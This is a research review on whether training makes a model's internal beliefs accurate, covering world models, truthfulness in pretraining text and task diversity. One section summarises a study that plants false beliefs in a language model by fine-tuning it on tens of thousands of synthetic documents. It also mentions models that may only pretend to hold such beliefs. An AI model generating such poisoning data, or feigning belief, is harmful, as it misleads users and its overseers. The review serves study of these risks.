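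Part of the problem may be the training method. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero-style losses, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model or even the correct values, and proposes corrections. It also finds that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values accurately, as in the three-state example, but that learning the real probabilities still has advantages.

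Later tests mostly support the findings of He and colleagues. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to turn MuZero's internal states back into pictures. In small-board Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the predicted positions were still good after a few moves but blurred by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse and often left out small moving objects like the ball. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects many of these errors, although very large searches made the program play worse.

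In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three newer systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple tasks whose physics is fully known. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards although their predictions went wrong within a few steps, especially when they learned from images. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and values and propose actions, which left a planner with only the learned model of the physics. Versions with accurate models did as well as before, but those that had learned the pendulum and pole-balancing tasks from images did far worse, so the removed parts had been compensating for an inaccurate model.

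They also looked at a single TD-MPC2 network trained on 30 tasks, and found no correlation between how much reward it earned on a task and how accurately it predicted what would happen there. They didn't compare it with networks trained on one task, so we can't tell whether training on 30 made it more accurate. But the result is consistent with Dalla Riva's simulations, where good performance was also weak evidence of accuracy.

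The results in *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) are harder to reconcile with the view that training on many goals produces accuracy. Its agents learn from recordings of simulated robots and then have to reach whatever state the experimenter names. The model learns only to predict how many steps an imagined state is from the goal. Across 17 sets of recordings, the agents' average success rate was 63%, compared with 33% for the strongest comparable method that doesn't plan. The model's predictions of the next internal state were orders of magnitude worse than those of a model trained to make them, and when Hu and Xu added that training, success rates fell.

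The large error doesn't necessarily contradict the theory of value equivalence, although it appears to. It measures the distance between two internal states, one imagined and one formed from a real observation. Two such states can be far apart and still imply the same number of steps to every goal, much as two maps can use different colours for the same roads, so the error doesn't show that the model was wrong about the routes. Training also used only goals that came later in the same recording, which is far short of testing every goal from every state.

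### Checking one transition at a time

If an agent's model is accurate in some places and not in others, a single guarantee for the whole model may be impossible. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *World Models in Pieces* for agents that choose without randomness and consider only the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is perfect, for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which it fails more often than that.

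Small shortcomings compound over a long goal. An agent that manages one step 90% as well as the best possible agent will manage 50 steps in a row only about 0.5% as well. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which sets a maximum length for the goals. But the theorem guarantees an accurate model only when the goals are long, and an imperfect agent can't maintain the required performance as they get longer.

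Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They use goals for which the best possible chance of success depends only on the probability P of that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is d, which must be below one half, and the longest goal has depth n, the estimate of P that they read off from its choices satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)) + d × P(1 − P) / (1 − 2d)

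For goals of depth n = 100, with a failure rate of 1% and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.008. With a failure rate of 10%, it can be nearly 0.04, and increasing n barely reduces it because the second part of the formula doesn't depend on n.

The procedure is seriously limited because the person using it must already know P or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues show that the agent's choices alone would not be enough, because if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false world in which the same choices would have been good. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge may think it is closed, or she may be bad at planning routes.

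Another experiment applied the method to an agent that planned with an incomplete model of a 625-cell maze. When a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it, the agent wandered and often got stuck in a loop. The experiment shows that an agent can look competent if its goals happen to avoid the gaps in its model. It doesn't show that selection creates such gaps, because these came from limited exploration.

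### Orbits without forces

Training a system to predict can also leave gaps in its beliefs, even though log loss is stricter than reward. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

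Vafa and colleagues then trained the same network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searched for a formula to match its predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out distance. When they gave a simpler predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

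The network hardly needed Newton's law of gravitation to predict the planets' positions. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse, and a network that can recognise and continue that ellipse will predict the next position very well. Johannes Kepler used ellipses to predict planetary positions in the seventeenth century, before Newton explained why the orbits have that shape.

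Part of the failure may also be due to the test. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. A list of the planet's positions therefore contains hardly any information about the size of the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the planet's mass out of the force. They also gave the network ordinary coordinates, whereas the earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. What the new network learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force only roughly. With only the last two, the reverse was true.

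The network that saw more past points made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. The network with the lower loss had therefore learned Kepler's description rather than Newton's. The planet does follow an ellipse, so this belief isn't false, but the difference between the two descriptions would matter if a second star passed by and the orbit stopped being an ellipse. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that represents forces could handle a case so unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

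The board game Othello gives a clearer case of a belief that is wrong but good enough. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far, and then trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour, but many of these boards allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves.

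### Arithmetic from many small rules

A system can also succeed by using many narrow rules, each roughly right, without a general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, answer questions like "226 − 68 =" in a single step. By replacing parts of the network's activity and seeing how the answers changed, they narrowed the calculation down to about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons.

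Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. No single rule like this is enough to answer the question, but several together can be. If some neurons promote answers from 150 to 180 and others promote answers ending in 8, both groups promote only 158, 168 and 178. A third group that promotes answers from 140 to 160 would leave only 158.

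Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on questions that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other questions. Nikankin and colleagues also examined a model called Pythia at different stages of its training. The rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest stage when it was good at arithmetic, and no general method had replaced them by the end of training.

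Researchers still disagree about how far this goes. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts it with studies that found more orderly mechanisms, such as separate pathways for separate digits, and leaves the question open. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that one model may use both rules of thumb and exact calculation. Llama3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it can't work digit by digit, as children learn to, unless it first recovers the digits. We can infer little from any of this about a model that writes out its working.

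Errors on unfamiliar cases tend to reveal that a system relies on narrow rules. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites models that were good at ordinary addition but did badly when the sums used unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. A system with a single belief about what addition is would not make these errors.

### When is good enough stable?

People also get by on simple rules, even when their goals change. In *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals*, Davis, Bramley and colleagues ran two experiments that varied how useful it would be to learn what causes what in a changing environment. The participants' behaviour fitted simple rules for reacting to the current situation, and they did not build causal models. The researchers concluded that people keep their representations simple even where richer ones might be worthwhile. People can learn causes when they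 have reason to, but having several goals may not be enough to make them do so if simple reactions serve all of those goals tolerably well.

A network has limited room, and rare mistakes add very little to its loss. Suppose that in one prediction out of every million, a model gives the right word a probability of 50% when it could have learned to be certain. Correcting this would lower its average loss by about 0.0000007. Going from 98% to 99% on a kind of prediction that makes up one in every hundred would lower the loss by about 0.0001, or nearly 150 times as much. If there is room for only one of these improvements, the model reaches a lower loss by making the second and remaining uncertain about the rare case.

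More data of the same kind doesn't change this comparison, because both cases keep the same share of the total. More varied data changes the comparison only if it makes the rare case more common or makes the same knowledge useful elsewhere. A larger network also helps, by making room for both improvements.

Narrow rules can last for a similar reason. If a robot can store a separate rule for each of the ten bridges in a town, and those rules predict as well as a general one would, the loss does not favour the general rule. The general rule has an advantage only when there are too many cases to store separately, as with the vast number of goals that Cifuentes counted. Limited capacity can therefore favour a crude model when there are few goals and a general one when there are very many.

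Beliefs that are good enough for a system's current behavior are most likely to fail when that behavior changes, because the system then relies on predictions that its training hardly tested. MuZero is partly protected because it keeps playing while it trains, so each new policy produces data about its own results. He and colleagues found that at every stage the model was most accurate for the policy the agent was then using. A model trained once on a fixed set of recordings or texts lacks this protection, and its mistakes about what it has never tried will remain until somebody collects the missing data.

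## When training text contains both truths and errors, which does a language model learn?

A model that learns from a fixed collection of text cannot look outside it to check which of two conflicting statements is right. People write many false things, and log loss measures only how well the model predicts what they wrote.

Suppose that 70% of the magazine articles that mention how much of the brain people use say ten percent, which is a myth, and 30% say all of it. A model has to predict the next words of such an article and has no other clue about which claim is coming. If it gives the myth a probability p, its average loss is

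−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7 and a loss of 0.61. A model that gave the truth a probability of 90% would have an average loss of 1.64. Pre-training therefore pushes a model to give the myth a probability of 70% in these articles, even if the model represents the truth correctly.

The best probability to assign the myth depends on the context. If only 1% of neurology textbooks repeat it, the best predictor gives it a 1% probability in that kind of text. To predict both magazines and textbooks well, a model has to store both claims and learn which appears in which kind of text. Varied text can therefore teach a model that people disagree and who holds each view, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model who is right.

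### TruthfulQA

In 2021 the researchers Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. Larger models generally did worse on it, as one would expect if learning to predict text better includes learning its myths better. Jason Wei and colleagues found a year later that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size, as Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) recount in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. (Hallucinations, where a model makes up a detail that no text contained, are a different problem and depend partly on how developers grade answers.)

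The test is now mainly of historical interest. *Judging by the Cover* describes a simple classifier that uses six features of an answer's wording, chiefly negation, and is not given the question. It distinguishes true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, which is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public leaderboard in September 2026. The leaderboard scores measure something different, because those models had to answer the questions, but a good score need not reflect knowledge.

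*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* had already corrected a flaw in the benchmark's multiple-choice versions. It reports that models scored about the same before and after the correction, so the older results are probably sound. *When Benchmarks Age* (2026) found that a considerable portion of the questions in five popular factual tests, including TruthfulQA, had outdated answers. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps some questions in its newer FACTS tests private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

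### When the errors disagree

Suppose a hundred documents give the year a bridge opened. Forty correctly give 1932, and the other sixty are wrong. If the sixty all give different years, a model that matches the frequencies in the text gives 1932 a probability of 40% and each wrong year 1%. If the sixty all copied the same misprint, 1923, the model gives 1923 a probability of 60%. The model's most probable answer is therefore correct in the first case but wrong in the second.

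Varied errors make each wrong answer less likely, but the true answer has a probability of 40% whether or not the errors agree. A program that picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, will therefore be wrong 60% of the time in either case. The errors don't all have to differ for the true answer to be the most likely one. For example, 1932 is still the most likely answer if thirty documents say 1923 and thirty say 1931.

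Careless slips tend to vary between sources, but myths, propaganda and copied misprints tend not to. Adding sources therefore helps if their errors are independent, and does little if the sources copy each other. Models that learned from the same misprint would also agree with one another, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

The model in these examples has seen the question many times. It has to generalise to answer a new question, and the truth might then have a further advantage, because correct solutions to a mathematical problem follow rules, unlike careless errors. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

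The main experiment trained small transformers, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random. For example, a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another version the errors followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

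Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct solutions by comparing the probability it assigns to the correct solution with the probability it assigns to a single wrong one. Krestnikov shows that this exaggerates the preference when errors vary. Suppose the training text gives the correct answer to a type of problem half the time and one of ten equally common wrong answers the other half. A model that merely copies these frequencies assigns 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong answer. In every comparison, the correct answer then has 50/55, or 91%, of the two answers' combined probability, although the model has no preference for it.

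Krestnikov therefore calculated the correct answer's share of the combined probability of the correct answer and all the wrong answers that the error-making program could have produced. A model that copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50% on this measure. The 86-million-parameter models scored 59.0% when the errors were random. They would have scored 77.6% if the measure had counted only the wrong answer from the training text, and they rated the correct answer more likely than that wrong answer in 87.4% of cases.

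The smaller models showed no preference for the truth on this text. On a second set of problems, which each appeared only once, models with 12 million parameters or more preferred the truth, and the score reached 59.4% at 86 million. Against the consistent false rules, the score was between 43.5% and 48.8%. It was below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

Even the nine-point preference may be partly an artefact, because the measure ignores wrong answers that the error-making program could not have produced. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to the correct answer, 35% to wrong answers the program could have produced, and 15% to other wrong answers. The correct answer's share is then 50/85, which is also 59%, even though the model has matched the true frequency of 50% exactly. Krestnikov acknowledges that the measure could be biased for models trained on contradictory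 text.

A later experiment used larger models and a third kind of error, which varied from problem to problem but in a predictable way. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus a number from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry to use. The correct answer's share of the probability was:

| Errors in the training text | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
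|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Varied but predictable | 43.4% | 43.7% |

Varied errors therefore give the truth no advantage if the model can learn to predict them. But the low scores in the last row do not show that the models favored the false system. The correct answer still had about 65% of the probability when compared with the wrong answer that the table would have produced, and the models may just have been less confident in their arithmetic.

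The frequency of the errors also mattered. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was 36%, compared with the 20% that copying the frequencies would give. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72% of cases, rising to 90% when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most likely solution, those trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time and those trained with consistent errors 35.5%. This is expected from the bridge example, since the most likely answer can be correct simply because the errors are split among different wrong answers.

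Krestnikov originally explained the preference for truth by compression. A few rules summarise all the correct solutions, but a network would have to store random errors one by one, so one with limited room might favour the truth because it takes less space. If so, the preference should grow as the false system gets more complicated. In one test, as the number of competing false rules rose from one to ten, the pairwise scores rose steeply, but the correct answer's share of the total fell from 48% to 39%. In another, as a single false system needed more stored numbers, the share in the largest models stayed between 51% and 56%.

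The November version of the paper therefore withdraws three claims from the first version, published in March: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that consistent errors score below chance, and that the preference appears in models of every size. Compression could still explain the remaining preference, but the experiments do not measure compression.

In a smaller experiment that is particularly relevant to variety of tasks, Krestnikov added problems in which a consistent false rule had to pass a check from another area of mathematics. The smallest models then gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one in 71% of cases, up from 47%, and the largest did so in 60.5%, up from 51%. The summed measure is not available for this test, so these figures are only suggestive. They fit the idea that a consistent error becomes a disadvantage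 when the model has to use it for something else and the results conflict. For instance, the false rule for brackets gives 2(3 + 4) = 10, but adding first and then multiplying gives 14.

### How a network could come to represent truth

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones in a language model's internal activity, at least on sentences like those used to train the probe. A model could store myths and facts without distinguishing them, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests why it might learn the distinction. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. If an article says that the Moon landing was a hoax, a model that represents this as false can more easily predict that the article will also say the Earth is flat.

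To see whether this pattern is enough, they trained small networks on an artificial language. Each example makes two statements, such as one about a country's capital and one about a politician's nationality. In a share ρ of the examples both statements are correct, and in the rest both contain a random answer. After a false first statement, the network does better if it stops expecting the correct answer to the second. If there are very many possible answers, noticing the falsehood lowers the average loss on the second answer by

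−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The gain is 0.69 if half the examples are true, 0.056 if 99% are true, and nothing if all of them are.

When 99% of the examples were true, a network with a single layer memorised the correct answers within 1,000 batches of examples, and at first predicted them confidently even after a false statement. Its internal activity began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At around the same time, it became less confident of the correct answer after a false statement. The separation still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. A few errors in the text may therefore help a model learn to recognise errors.

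The network detects a falsehood by comparing the answer it has learned with the one in the text. The two largely cancel out when they match, leaving a smaller signal than when they differ. The network then rescales its activity, which makes the next prediction sharper when the remaining signal is small. This process doesn't need a list of true statements or stylistic cues.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text. It gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. After false sentences, shifting the model's internal activity toward the average for true sentences tended to make the correct answer more likely again. This supports the idea that real models use some estimate of how truthful a text is, but it doesn't show that they learned to do this in the same way.

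The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly false. Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label usually means that the event did not happen according to the article, such as a planned strike that did not take place, so an article can include such events without stating anything false.

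A more basic limitation is that the "true" answer in the artificial language is the most frequent one, so the network learns to detect agreement with the rest of its training data. If 60 out of 100 documents gave the same wrong year for the bridge, 1923 instead of 1932, a network of this kind would treat 1923 as the truth and 1932 as a sign of an unreliable text.

### What truthful sources have in common

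Joshi and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole sources. They suggest that a model groups the writers of its training text into "personas", or clusters of writers with something in common. If writers who are right about medicine also tend to be right about history, and perhaps write in a similar style, a model can learn a general truthful persona and apply it to new subjects.

They tested this with imaginary authors who wrote equations. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, so 3 ∘ 2 might equal 5 under the symbol's true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version of the training text, two authors were mostly right about all four symbols and a third was mostly wrong about all of them. In the other version, each of the three was right about only two symbols, with little overlap. The network also saw a new author who was right about three of the symbols, and had to predict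 how this author would use the fourth.

When the text included consistently truthful authors, the network predicted that the new author would be right again. Without them, it predicted the false meaning, because the author who most resembled the new one was wrong about the fourth symbol. Both versions of the text contained the true meaning of every symbol, but only the first included a group of authors who were reliable across subjects. A model may therefore learn less about truthfulness from a thousand sources that are each right about one topic and wrong about the rest than from a few that are right about many topics.

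The network seems to have computed the true answer even when it predicted a false one. In the version with truthful authors, probes recovered the true answer from its internal activity in 92 to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79 to 96%, whichever kind of author was writing. A little further training might therefore make a model more truthful by changing which answer it outputs, without teaching it any facts.

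Joshi and colleagues looked for this in a real model by training Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and testing it on others. Its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% according to people. Training on false answers lowered the automatic grader's figure from 39% to 10%. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct, and the model might have learned mainly to contradict the question. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another test, training on true answers raised the share that people judged truthful only from 54% to 59%, within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. These results suggest that Alpaca had learned something about truthfulness that carried over to other questions, but that training on true answers helped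 much less outside TruthfulQA.

### Learning which source to trust

A model might also learn more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using models including the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag for the source and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias.

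In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions of aliases together with questions and answers about them. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, if a fitting definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, all of them correct. Some had one of these two tags, and others had a third tag that was new to the model. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag than when they had the unreliable one. No question in the second stage had rewarded this difference, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from definitions with each tag.

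The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Oddly, when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that had the third tag than with those that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not have a full explanation. They found that, after the first stage, learning a definition and learning the matching answers changed the parameters in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the other tag, but they do not know why.

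A source's overall reliability could also matter more than whether a particular definition was true. When the tags were right 95% of the time instead of always, the model absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source.

The model could identify the unreliable source only because other training text contradicted it. Varied sources can provide such contradictions. If a hundred almanacs copy a mountain's height from the same mistaken survey, one hiker's accurate reading will look like the error. But if hikers' readings, maps and satellite data all agree on a different height, they could show that the almanacs are unreliable, and a model might then give less weight to the almanacs' other figures. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the same process could lead a model to trust conspiracy theories if enough text seems to support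 them.

### Planting a false belief

Instead of mixing true and false statements, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave trained models a large body of text in support of a single falsehood. They wanted to know whether a model would really come to believe it or would only repeat it. They used 24 false claims in four groups:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
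- earlier events that were plausible but had not happened
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- obvious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square

Slocum and colleagues had one language model write 40,000 documents for each false claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The false belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

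A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. For most of the claims, the models kept defending the falsehood through four rounds of debate with a model that pointed out contradictions. Telling them that they had recently learned something false had only a slight effect. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) of extra reasoning also had only a slight effect. Models that were only told to treat a claim as true often gave it up under pressure.

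Obvious falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to believe the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to separate true statements from false ones inside a smaller model, including 20 false claims and 20 true ones that it had learned in this way. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A probe might detect a false claim because of some quirk in the documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. The failures are more informative, because they suggest that the model represented some falsehoods much as it represented facts.

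In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of writing prompts used to produce them from one to 20,000. Greater variety made little difference to how the models answered direct questions about the false claim, but it made them much more likely to use the claim in practical tasks, in reasoning about its consequences and in rough estimates. The varied documents connected the claim with many other things the model knew. Varied data can therefore make a repeated claim much closer to a belief, whether the claim is true or false.

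The obvious falsehoods were probably harder to plant because they conflicted with much more of what the models had already learned. An inverse cube law of gravity contradicts the training text about orbits and tides, whereas hardly anything depends on whether a certain golfer turned down a contract. This is similar to Krestnikov's result with mathematical checks. The models were trained on the false documents at the end, with almost nothing to contradict them, so the experiment does not show what would happen if thousands of varied true documents appeared alongside the false ones.

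The apparent reliability of the documents mattered less than Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results might suggest. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference, although removing technical language weakened the belief somewhat. Consistency between the documents and a clear statement of the claim mattered more. Models may have learned to give famous names little weight because, in ordinary text, a famous name is a much less dependable sign of truth than the tags in the earlier experiment, which predicted exactly which definitions were right.

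Planted beliefs do not always change a model's behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on artificial documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these topics, but not when asked loosely related questions or given practical tasks. The documents were meant to change attitudes, which may be harder to shift than factual beliefs, such as a belief about an oven temperature.

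The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects more generally that existing tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to. Planting beliefs that would be harmful to act on is a partial remedy, since a model might refuse to pretend to hold them, but the post reports that this does not always work. Under the functional definition, the two cases differ only if the model drops the claim in some situation. The bakery estimate is useful evidence because the question does not mention the false temperature, so a model that was only pretending would have to continue without being prompted to.

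## Does more varied training bring a model's internal picture closer to the world?

Slocum and colleagues got a model to hold a false belief more deeply by varying the documents that supported it, so variety does not make a model's beliefs more accurate if every source repeats the same error. It might still help when the data are correct but incomplete. A network trained on such data could learn the rules behind the cases it has seen, or only memorise those cases. Researchers test this by building small worlds whose rules they know, training networks on more or less varied samples, and comparing what the networks learn with the rules.

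### A threshold number of tasks

The clearest of these experiments uses linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other quantities. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M lists of eight weights at random and trained a transformer on problems that used them. Each problem contains up to 16 examples based on the same list. An example consists of eight numbers and their weighted sum with some random noise added. The transformer has to predict each sum from its eight numbers and the earlier examples, without being given the weights. After training, the researchers tested it on problems that used new lists.

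With a single weight, this would be like working out a city's taxi fare per kilometre from a few receipts. Suppose the training data cover two cities, which charge 0.5 and 1, and the network then sees receipts from a third city, which charges 2. One strategy is to memorise the training fares and look for the one that fits best. After a ride of 2 km that cost 4, this strategy settles on a fare of 1, which is the less wrong of the two, and more receipts will never move it to 2. Another strategy, called ridge regression, estimates the fare from the receipts themselves:

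estimated fare = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Here x is the length of a ride, y is its price, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the experiment. The estimate is 1.88 after one such ride and 1.99 after ten.

Memorising is the better strategy on the training tasks, because it excludes fares that no training city charges. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they had memorised the list, and they did badly on new tasks. Networks trained on more tasks behaved more like ridge regression. Further training on examples of the same tasks moved networks toward the memorised list below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and toward ridge regression above it, even though the list would have given a lower training loss.

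In the main comparison, every network trained on 128 million sequences regardless of the number of tasks, so the change came from variety, not the amount of data. A network that relies on the list can only track which of the known rules applies. Above the threshold, the network would also respond correctly to a rule unlike any in the list, so it tracks the truth over a much wider range of situations.

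Raventós and colleagues call this task diversity. In the terms used here, it is closer to variety of environments, because the task is always to predict the next sum and only the hidden rule changes.

The training tasks did not have to cover every possible list of weights. When the researchers raised the number of weights from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible lists grew exponentially.

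### Why networks stop memorising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in regression, in guessing the mix of balls in an urn, and in learning labels for items. They explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Each new task lengthens the memorised list but not the general method, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

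The trade-off also explains why some networks learn the general method and later lose it. With a moderate number of tasks, the network learns this simpler method early, but with further training it memorises the list of tasks, which gives a lower loss.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks to predict the next symbol, out of ten possible symbols, in sequences produced by K different sets of rules. Each set gives the chance that one symbol follows another. The general method, which works for any set of rules, is to count which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

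They found two thresholds for K. Below the lower one, a network memorises the sets of rules. Between the two, it learns to count and then gradually switches to memorised rules. Above the upper threshold, it appears to keep counting indefinitely, probably because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many sets. As K approaches the upper threshold, the counting phase lasts about four times as long each time the remaining distance halves. A network that generalises when an experiment ends could therefore still switch to memorising with more training. Raventós and colleagues checked for this by training small networks four times as long, and their threshold didn't change.

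The amount of variety needed also depends on the network. In the regression experiments, making a small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, although widening a larger one had no effect. Penalising large parameters lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Nobody knows whether large language models are above or below such a threshold. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to count the tasks in a large collection of text.

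### Many tasks that are nearly the same

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separated the number of tasks from how much they differ. A thousand cities with almost identical fares, for example, would be many tasks but not very varied ones. The researchers defined each task by a list of ten weights, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained the networks only on tasks whose directions were within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested them on all directions, including the one opposite the fixed direction.

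Networks trained on angles up to about 105° did well on new tasks inside the training range and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did equally well inside and outside the range. With noisy examples, this change came at about 135°. In another 480 networks, the researchers varied both the angle and the number of tasks, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Some networks only memorised, some generalised within the training range, and some generalised everywhere. A large number of similar tasks was not enough to make a network generalise everywhere.

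The jump to new tasks is smaller than these figures suggest. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed one, and over 99% lie within 135°, so the networks that generalised everywhere had trained on nearly the whole range. Still, the missing directions were up to 60° from the nearest training task, and a network that had ruled out everything outside its training range would have failed on them.

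Narrow training also had an advantage, because within their training range the specialised networks predicted better from a few examples than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about the weights. A learner biased towards the tasks it was trained on needs fewer examples when new tasks resemble them.

### Random routes and purposeful routes

The regression networks had to discover a new rule in every problem. Variety in training data may also affect how well a network learns one fixed world, such as a street map, from journeys through it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. They used three collections of routes: the shortest routes, routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the lengths of the streets,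 much as traffic might, and random walks.

The usual test is whether the network's next move is legal, but this can be very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time.

They therefore used stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different places, it should recognise continuations that are possible from only one of them. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

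| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with altered streets | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| A probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
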